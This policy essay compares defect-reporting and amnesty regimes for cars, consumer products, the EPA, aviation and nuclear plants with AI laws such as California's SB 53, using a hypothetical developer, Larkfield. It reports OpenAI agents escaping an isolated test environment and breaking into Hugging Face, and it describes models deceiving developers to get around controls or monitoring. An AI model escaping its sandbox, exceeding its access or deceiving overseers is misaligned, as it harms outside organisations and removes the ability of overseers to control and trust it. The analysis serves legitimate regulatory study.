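Prosecutors charged no individuals when they settled with GM, and they charged three Takata executives with fraud. Two executives in California, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, went to prison for the simpler offence of failing to report a dangerous product on time. They were part-owners of Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers made by a Chinese company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers* describes their prosecution as the first criminal case against executives for failing to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act.

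By September 2012, the two men knew from complaints and test results that the machines could catch fire. They did not tell the regulator for at least six months and kept selling the machines. Recall notices later linked more than 450 fires to dehumidifiers from the same manufacturer. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Chu to 38 months and Loh to 40. Prosecutors had asked for as much as ten years, according to Courthouse News, and the defence had asked for probation. Both men have appealed, as Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) notes. The Gree companies separately agreed to a $91 million criminal resolution, including a $500,000 fine for Gree USA.

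The jury convicted Chu and Loh of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the regulator, but acquitted them of wire fraud. A specific duty to report can evidently cover conduct that a jury doesn't consider wire fraud. The duty applies to directors and officers personally, and it begins when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is dangerous, even if nobody has drawn that conclusion. Under similar wording, Larkfield's executives might have had to report sixteen break-ins and five promising crashes, even though they had written "not reached".

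Personal liability also changes who is punished for concealment. Shareholders mostly pay for a fine, and the executive who decided to keep quiet may already have collected a bonus and left. An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. However, Chu and Loh had complaints and test results in front of them. An AI executive who fears prison could report sooner, or could arrange never to see the results.

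### Whether companies behaved better afterwards

There is little evidence that large penalties changed how car companies report. NHTSA couldn't verify that its data were complete, so a rise or fall in the number of reports would be weak evidence of a change in companies' behavior. Congress has since added rewards for auto-industry whistleblowers, which makes it even harder to attribute any change to the fines.

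The timing of the big cases doesn't show that penalties led to disclosure either. Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion in March 2014 for hiding defects from NHTSA, as the DOT Office of Inspector General told Congress, but GM had already disclosed its ignition switch defect the month before. The threat of 15 years in prison, in force from 2001, didn't stop GM or Takata from concealing defects. Any companies it did deter would be missing from the record, because the Justice Department doesn't issue press releases about manufacturers that report on time.

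Cases under consumer-product law are just as hard to interpret. Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026) records an $8 million criminal fine imposed on a seller of dangerous air conditioners less than a year after the Gree sentences. Because these cases can take more than a decade to reach sentencing, the fine doesn't show that the Gree sentences failed to deter.

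Honda is the best-documented case of a company changing its behaviour. The settlement required it to write new procedures, train its staff and pay for two outside audits. Chang, Honda's senior manager for TREAD reporting, told NHTSA that the first audit had raised three points and that the company was fixing them. NHTSA closed the case in April 2016, though its *ODI Resume* (2016) adds that the closure was not a judgement on Honda's performance.

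Some of the improvement came before the fine. After NHTSA's two employees compared spreadsheets and telephoned about the missing incidents, Honda told its staff in early 2012 to fill in the date field on every claim, and Klein found that this had largely worked. The call didn't get Honda to report the claims it had already missed, or to correct the other database fault and the narrow reading. But a check by two people had led Honda to fix part of the problem more than two years before the $70 million penalty, which suggests that NHTSA could have achieved a good deal by checking more often.

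## What AI laws require developers to report

American carmakers must report a safety defect they know about, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. By contrast, the first laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to report harm that has already happened. They impose much weaker duties to report test results showing that a model could cause harm, which is the information developers have most reason to withhold.

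### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

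Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The statute recognises four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
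4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

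A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both periods start at discovery, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may never have to report.

Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers their capability thresholds. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

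Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large frontier developers also may not misstate how well they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so one that failed to report an incident would break the law but not risk this fine.

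### Whether a developer must report a finding

Suppose Larkfield, a large developer, finds that its unreleased model has reached the cyberattack threshold in the company's framework, but nothing has gone wrong yet. SB 53 applies to the finding as follows.

| Duty | Does it cover the finding? | When must Larkfield disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | No, a test result is not one of the four kinds | Never |
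| Publish a report when releasing a model | Yes, in a summary of the results of risk assessments | By the day of release |
| Send summaries on internal use | Yes, if it forms part of an assessment of risk from internal use | Usually within three months, in confidence |
| Make no false statements | Only if Larkfield says something misleading about the risk | No deadline |
| Follow its own framework | Only if the framework promises a report | Whenever the framework says |

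Of these duties, only the release report clearly makes a finding public. Sharing a model with others mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as a release. Larkfield never has to publish the report if the finding leads it to shelve the model. A developer that holds its model back because of a finding can therefore keep the finding from the public for longer than one that releases the model anyway.

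The internal-use summaries fill part of this gap, but they go only to the state, and California's public records law doesn't apply to them. They also cover only risks from internal use. A finding that a model can break into networks without human help is clearly relevant to those risks, but a finding that it could help a customer build a biological weapon might not be, although a dishonest employee could misuse the same ability.

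A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, but Larkfield couldn't skip assessments altogether. Its framework has to describe how it assesses internal risks, and it must follow that description. However, it decides how demanding the assessments are, so under-elicitation is still easy.

A quarterly schedule can also be too slow. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a developer sends a summary every thirteen weeks, a six-week period has about a 46% chance of including a reporting date. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers instead write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

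Developers also mostly decide what goes in the summaries. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that SB 53 doesn't specify what information about internal use a developer must provide. Larkfield could probably send a few sentences giving its conclusion and leave out the score. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers should disclose, among other things, how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones in areas such as cyber-offence. That would come close to a duty to report findings. They would let developers give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders, because these could reveal research strategy and push competitors to speed up.

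California's legislature seems to have wanted information about capabilities. It explains in the statute's opening section that incident reports will help the government respond if models develop advanced capabilities that threaten the public. Yet most of the incidents it listed require that a model has already hurt someone.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act for this. A developer may see its model help a user with a biological weapon but never learn what the user did next. The paper proposes requiring a report before anyone confirms harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. This would improve reporting for models in use, but it would probably still miss Larkfield's finding, since severe harm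 may not be likely while the model stays on Larkfield's secure servers.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles SB 53. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, the two main differences are that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and more detailed safety frameworks. An earlier version of the act covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). New York will therefore receive reports sooner than California, but about the same narrow set of events. Illinois also has a framework inspired by SB 53.

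The European rules cover more developers than California's. Kodama and Chen explain that, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver, the AI Act's safety requirements apply to any company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, which is a tenth of California's threshold. Most of the leading developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

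| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour reports | January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
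| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, as California defines it | 72 hours | State authorities | January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | European AI Office | As above |
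| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days | European AI Office | As above |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | European AI Office | As above |

The European code is broader in one important way, because developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if it injures nobody. It also requires more follow-up, with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report that analyses the root cause. But all four European triggers are events, so, as in California, a capability finding alone would have to reach the authority by another route, such as the reports on each model that the code requires. Charnock and colleagues find that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what developers should disclose about internal use.

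### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first major test of SB 53. California concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack because it did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

This is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of incident. The attack isn't known to have killed or injured anyone. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, which is far short of a billion dollars of damage.

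It is less clear whether the escape fits the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer. The agents certainly defeated OpenAI's controls when they escaped from an isolated testing environment. The exception for tests may not apply, because the test measured whether they could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. It is harder to say whether they used deception or simply broke out. The answer matters for the legal duty to report, but much less to the companies whose systems an escaped model can reach.

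OpenAI disclosed the attack a day after linking it to its agents, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference. New York's 72-hour rule probably would not have applied either, because it uses California's definition. The European code seems more likely to cover such a break-in, although a key model in the attack was unreleased, which might complicate the case.

Pho reports that Wiener blames Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's broader 2024 bill, and later signing a narrower law. According to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, the vetoed bill included prohibitions on deployment, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board.

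### The missing risk tiers

The second test concerns a promise OpenAI made in order to comply with SB 53. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, the company committed to assessing every new model in four areas: cyber-offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It assigns each model a tier from one to three in each area, and higher tiers require different safeguards.

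*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the model itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of these tiers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its approach was still based on its older Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework, which is how the public learned that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

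This is a reasonable answer for cybersecurity, where OpenAI published a conclusion more alarming than a tier number would have been. It is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company less than two months before Astra's release, so an assessment would have been particularly useful.

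If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, the dispute is over whether it summarised its results adequately. If it didn't assign them at all, it may have failed to follow its own framework, which is a separate violation. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened.

The case also shows a drawback of holding companies to promises they write themselves. A company that promises more than the law requires has more ways to break the law. OpenAI's four areas match those in the European code and include harmful manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to cover. If the attorney general penalised OpenAI for the missing tiers, other developers might respond by promising less.

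### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI mainly under older laws. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents into other organisations' systems, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. Neither claim is directly under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so it might allow the state to rely on a breach of another statute.

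The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. These figures count losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI had said that its review of past activity would take months, so it may still have been examining some of the unpublished cases. If the figures are right, OpenAI had made public no more than a third of the incidents it had disclosed to the state. One possible reason for the gap is that the state can compel answers, and Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October.

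Bonta says that even the state doesn't know the full extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

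The fines in the suit are small. California wants $2,500 from each of two named defendants for every violation it proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could harm the company far more than the fines.

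### What a $1 million penalty can deter

In the calculation used for Larkfield, the restriction costs the company $3 billion, and it has a 30% chance of getting caught if it conceals the finding. A penalty of $1 million for a single violation would not be enough to make Larkfield report even if discovery were certain, because the fine would be one three-thousandth of the cost of the restriction.

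Penalties for several violations would add up, but the statute doesn't explain how to count violations. The table shows how many violations, each penalized at the maximum, would make reporting cheaper for Larkfield than not reporting.

| Cost of the restriction | If discovery is certain | If the chance is 30% | If the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 3,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| $300 million | 300 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
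| $10 million | 10 | 34 | 200 |

Larkfield would struggle to commit that many. Suppose it hid its finding for a year and in that time published one misleading release report, sent four misleading summaries to the state and broke its own framework once. Those six violations would cost it at most $6 million. With a 30% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be at most $1.8 million.

SB 53 also does little to deter skipped tests. Testing and reporting honestly became worthwhile for Larkfield only once the expected penalty reached $200 million. If Larkfield skipped a test it had committed to in its framework, the maximum penalty would again be $1 million per violation.

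The chance of discovery may well be below 30%. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A watchdog could easily notice the missing tiers because OpenAI had published both the promise and the models' safety reports. If Larkfield kept a test result in its files, a watchdog would have nothing to compare.

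These figures leave out lawsuits, lost customers and court orders, which could cost Larkfield much more than the fine. They also overstate how much SB 53 discourages honesty. The law requires Larkfield to halt only if it has promised to, the fine for breaking that promise is again at most $1 million per violation, and Larkfield can rewrite the promise if it publishes its reasons. A developer that reported its finding and then openly carried on would risk little more in fines than one that kept quiet. If developers hide findings under SB 53, they are probably less worried about fines than about their reputation, their customers or stricter governments elsewhere.

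### Evidence as the purpose

Supporters of SB 53 can reasonably object that this calculation judges the law by a purpose it doesn't have. The legislature said it intended "to create more transparency" and acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly describes the law as structured transparency that builds the evidence needed for later regulation.

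*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how California should put SB 53 into practice, develops this defence. It argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing better information. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims.

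Singer also helped write the California report that first proposed this approach, so he isn't an impartial judge of it. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports. Even so, Singer and colleagues call SB 53 only a first step and say California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

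The defence is convincing about the size of the fines, because a law that asks for information can work with small penalties if companies have little to lose by answering. The defence is less convincing about findings, because an authority trying to learn how dangerous AI is becoming needs test results at least as much as reports of deaths. The Stanford analysis makes a related criticism, that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance.

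It is also hard to know how much evidence the law has produced that companies wouldn't have published anyway. Anthropic announced its precautionary ASL-3 protections in May 2025, four months before the governor signed SB 53. California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents, which will omit companies' names, is due on January 1, 2027. If the state applies its reading of the threshold consistently, the summary won't include the Hugging Face break-in.

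### Proposals to widen the duties

On August 22, 2026, a month after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise confidential information (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

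Engadget called this a reversal, saying that OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* more carefully describes a change of emphasis. It points out that OpenAI, in its August 2025 letter to Newsom, asked for state rules to fit with federal and international ones but did not mention SB 53.

Developers have to report only what they discover, and OpenAI had not been monitoring all its training runs. The proposal addresses this weakness by making monitoring compulsory, so developers would find it harder to avoid discovering an incident. OpenAI was already expanding its own monitoring, so a legal duty would cost it relatively little and would make competitors bear similar costs. But the proposal covers what models do, not what tests show they could do, so it would not change the reporting requirements for Larkfield's finding.

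California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department doesn't have to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to take that up separately.

Congress is considering broader rules. CNA describes one bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. It would cover failed attempts, which SB 53 often doesn't. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking reasonable care to prevent harm. This might reveal test results, but only if the secretary asked for them.

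A federal law could also weaken the state ones. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that seeks a uniform national policy and discourages states from regulating AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Wiener has argued that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If Congress copied it unchanged, developers would still have no duty to promptly report a dangerous capability when they find it.

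## Whether waiving punishment brings in serious findings

Where the law doesn't oblige a developer to report a finding, an authority can still try to encourage reporting, usually by waiving or reducing the punishment for anyone who comes forward. American regulators have offered this to polluters, pilots, airlines and nuclear plants for decades, and the results give some idea of what people will admit to when they face little or no punishment.

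### A discount for confessing

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount for confessing has to be. In their model, an authority examines people at random with probability p and fines anyone who has broken the rule an amount F. Anyone who confesses first pays r instead and isn't examined. A wrongdoer who cares only about money will confess if r ≤ pF, where pF is the fine they could expect by keeping quiet.

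Suppose 100 factories stand along a river and 20 of them secretly dump waste. The authority inspects 30 factories a year at random and fines each offender $10 million, so a factory that dumps can expect to pay $3 million. If the authority charges $2.9 million for a confession, all 20 confess. Without the offer, it would have caught about six. The authority also needs only 24 inspections instead of 30 to cover 30% of the remaining 80 factories.

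Dumping stays almost as unattractive as before. A factory used to gain from dumping if it saved more than $3 million, and now it gains if dumping saves more than $2.9 million. The authority can make that difference as small as it likes. A full amnesty would remove the deterrent, since factories could dump freely and confess afterwards. Programmes that waive the whole penalty therefore tend to limit the offer to accidental violations.

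The discount works only while the authority keeps inspecting factories that haven't confessed. If it stopped, p would fall to zero and nobody would pay anything to confess. Kaplow and Shavell also assume that offenders know what they have done without investigating, and that confessing has no consequence beyond paying r. But an AI developer has to run expensive tests to learn what its model can do, and a report may stop its work.

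### Fines that discourage looking

The Coors Brewing Company discovered during a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, that spilled beer was giving off harmful and illegal ethanol emissions. State officials then sought more than $1 million in fines based on what Coors had disclosed. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) recount the case in *Environmental Self-Auditing* and note that the state would never have known about the violations without the company's review.

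In one model of the problem, a firm can't fix a hazard until it has investigated. But investigating leaves behind documents and informed employees, which make the regulator more likely to find any hazard the firm doesn't fix. In one example, the chance of detection is 30% if the firm has investigated and 15% if it hasn't.

Suppose a leak does $1 million of harm and would cost $600,000 to repair. The regulator sets the fine at $3.33 million so that a firm that knows about the leak will repair it. The expected fine for a firm that has investigated is 30% of that, or $1 million, which is more than the cost of the repair. But the expected fine for a firm that hasn't investigated is only 15%, or $500,000. That is $100,000 less than the repair, even before the cost of investigating. The firm therefore doesn't investigate, and the public bears $1 million of harm that a $600,000 repair could have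 prevented.

A discount for disclosure can correct this. The regulator could raise the fine to $6.67 million for a leak it finds itself and charge $1 million for one the firm reports. A firm that hasn't looked would then expect to pay $1 million. One that has looked could repair the leak for $600,000 or report it and pay the same $1 million, so investigating would no longer add to its expected fine.

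Pfaff and Sanchirico are wary of their own remedy because it assumes that firms report truthfully. A firm might disclose only its milder violations, hoping the regulator won't look further and find the worst ones. A firm that hadn't investigated at all might even invent a moderate problem to keep inspectors away from a serious one it suspected.

They also describe a remedy that needs no disclosure. In their example, 70% of the investigating firms that get caught are caught through a revealing internal document, compared with 20% of the others. The regulator can therefore treat such a document as a sign that the firm had at least looked, and charge it less. With these numbers, expected fines match the harm if the regulator charges one and a third times the harm when it has a document and eight times the harm when it doesn't. (Their text gives the lower figure as one-third, but their probabilities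 don't balance at that figure.)

Applied to AI, this would mean that if a dangerous model came to light, a developer with no test records would face a much larger penalty than one whose records showed the danger. That reverses the usual instinct to punish people more for what they knew. It would give Larkfield a reason to test and keep its logs, but the authority would still have to find out about the model on its own.

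### What companies confessed to the EPA

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. The EPA divides a fine into an "economic benefit" part, which takes back what the violator gained by breaking the rule, and a "gravity" part, which punishes it. A company that qualifies pays no gravity part, but it still pays the economic benefit. To qualify, it must:

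- find the violation through a systematic programme of audits, and not through monitoring that the law already requires;
- disclose it in writing within 21 days of discovery, before the EPA or anyone else would probably have found it;
- correct it, usually within 60 days, and take steps to prevent a repeat;
- cooperate with the EPA.

A company that found the violation in another voluntary way gets a 75% reduction in the gravity part of the penalty. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused serious harm or may have seriously endangered people or the environment. The EPA also gives a loose assurance that it won't recommend criminal prosecution.

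Industry groups called this inadequate. It was only a guideline for officials, so a company couldn't enforce it, and it didn't protect against private lawsuits. By 2000, 21 states had gone further and given audit documents some protection from use in court, and several of them also offered immunity. The EPA dismissed such laws as "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to withdraw regulatory powers from states that adopted them.

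The EPA presented its policy as a success, reporting that about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined 137 disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999. They compared the roughly 3,400 violations in those cases with violations the EPA found through ordinary enforcement in the same years.

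| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction for disclosure | $5,674 | $17,800 in the agency's own proceedings; $527,236 in court |

Most disclosures concerned paperwork. The telephone company GTE accounted for 600 violations, 511 of which were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. Under most of the laws, disclosed violations also drew smaller fines than violations of the same law that the EPA had found itself, so the pattern didn't depend only on which laws companies had broken.

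Part of this gap comes from how the cases were selected. EPA inspectors choose where to look, presumably for serious violations. The Audit Policy also excludes violations that did serious harm, so the worst cases couldn't appear among the disclosures. But many illegal emissions do far too little harm to be excluded, and companies reported very few of them.

Pfaff and Sanchirico offer an explanation that matters a good deal for AI. Let F be the full fine, x the share of it that the EPA will waive, and p the chance that the EPA would find the violation on its own. A company that reports pays F(1 − x), and one that keeps quiet expects to pay pF, so a company reports if x is greater than 1 − p. F cancels out, so making every fine ten times larger would not change which violations companies report.

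The EPA's offer is most attractive for violations that earned the company almost nothing. GTE's economic benefit was $52,264, and the gravity part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Confessing would save GTE money if it thought the chance of getting caught was above about 2%. If a factory saved $5 million by not installing a filter and faced another $5 million as punishment, the EPA would waive only half the fine, so the factory would gain by confessing only if it thought it had a better than even chance of getting caught.

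Other explanations fit the figures too. Paperwork failures may be easier to find than leaks. Private groups can sue over some environmental violations, and admitting to an illegal discharge exposes a company to such a suit more than admitting to a missing form does. Some companies may have disclosed small violations to distract the EPA from larger ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico couldn't test these explanations against one another with their data.

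### Who discloses, and whether they improve

If companies weigh the reduced penalty against the chance of being caught, those that expect an inspection should disclose more often. The evidence is divided. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Toffel and Short examined how enforcement affects the decision to disclose. They later summarised earlier work as showing that facilities are more likely to disclose after heavier scrutiny.

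*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence of this. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that hadn't used the policy but had been caught breaking environmental law in the same period. The comparison may hide the effect, because every company in the second group had already attracted the regulator's attention. The study also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that they mostly used it to disclose violations of reporting requirements.

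A company's report of a minor violation could still be useful if the company was policing itself well. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this on facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement. The whole sample contained 19,986 facilities. They compared how often each group had accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as from a ruptured tank.

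Releases fell by 20% at facilities that disclosed, relative to matched facilities that did not. That is about 0.35 fewer releases a year, compared with an earlier average of 1.7. Almost all of the improvement came from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. At facilities with recent violations, releases fell by 7%, which could easily have been due to chance.

Regulators inspected disclosing facilities 17% less often. They reduced inspections only for facilities with clean records, so disclosure doesn't seem to have misled them about the others. Some EPA staff told Toffel and Short that a disclosure made them more suspicious. The published version of the study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), reports that disclosing firms also complied better with regulations afterwards. Short was more cautious in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, saying that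 self-policing improves compliance under certain conditions.

These results are encouraging, but they come from facilities that chose to disclose. Matching them on past inspections can't rule out that they had already decided to run their plants better. Facilities also report their own accidental releases, and inspectors visited the disclosing facilities less often, so some releases may have gone unreported.

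The studies suggest that an AI authority can probably trust a developer a little more if the developer has a good record and admits to small faults, but they give no reason to think that it will admit to large ones.

### Pilots and airlines

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

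The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect such warnings but was a poor choice to receive them because it regulates and punishes pilots. It asked NASA, which could not punish anyone, to run a reporting system at the FAA's expense. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began on April 15, 1976. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

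Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report anything that worried them. A safety analyst reads each report and removes any details that could identify the sender. If a report suggests a hazard that needs fixing, NASA alerts the organisation responsible. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of selected reports, so pilots can learn from mistakes made at other airlines.

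The FAA won't fine pilots or suspend their licences for inadvertent violations they report promptly, although it may still record that they broke a rule. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes making such a report. He thought a controller had cleared him to enter restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction to stay out. He reported the mistake because NASA would protect his identity and the report gave him limited immunity.

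His case fits Kaplow and Shavell's formula well. A pilot who strays into controlled airspace often appears on radar, so p is high. Filing a report takes him a few minutes, and nothing he writes in it would stop him from flying again the next day. He also shares the regulator's interest in fixing the problem, since he could be the next pilot to mishear an instruction.

Nobody has measured how many accidents the system has prevented. In 2004 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme to evaluate it, according to Toffel and Short. NASA says that prevented accidents are unknowable. It can point to rules that drew on the reports, such as the 1981 ban on non-essential activity in the cockpit at critical stages of flight, but it has no count of serious hazards that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

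Airlines have a separate arrangement because a company's decisions matter more than a single pilot's mistake. Under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, a company can avoid a civil penalty for an inadvertent violation if it reports the violation promptly, before the agency learns of it another way. The company must also stop the violation immediately and make a lasting fix that satisfies the FAA. Violations that call into question the company's fitness to operate do not qualify.

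The duty to stop at once can be expensive. An airline that discovers it has missed a required inspection on twenty aircraft escapes the fine, but it has to ground them until it inspects them, so it loses ticket sales and has to rebook passengers. It can usually limit that loss by inspecting the aircraft in batches overnight, and it knows exactly what it has to do to get them flying again.

The programme's weak point is its reliance on FAA inspectors to enforce the grounding. Inspectors work closely with the airlines they oversee, and an accommodating one might let an airline that has disclosed a violation keep flying while it catches up. The airline would then escape both the fine and the restriction, and the public would bear the risk. The airline would also be free of the pressure of a penalty case, since the FAA agrees not to bring one after a disclosure.

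### Nuclear plants

American nuclear plants face a stricter version of the same bargain. They must report specified events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, such as certain reactor shutdowns. They must also report some conditions that engineers discover before anything goes wrong, such as a flaw that could have stopped a safety system from working. This is much closer to a duty to report capability findings than anything in California's SB 53.

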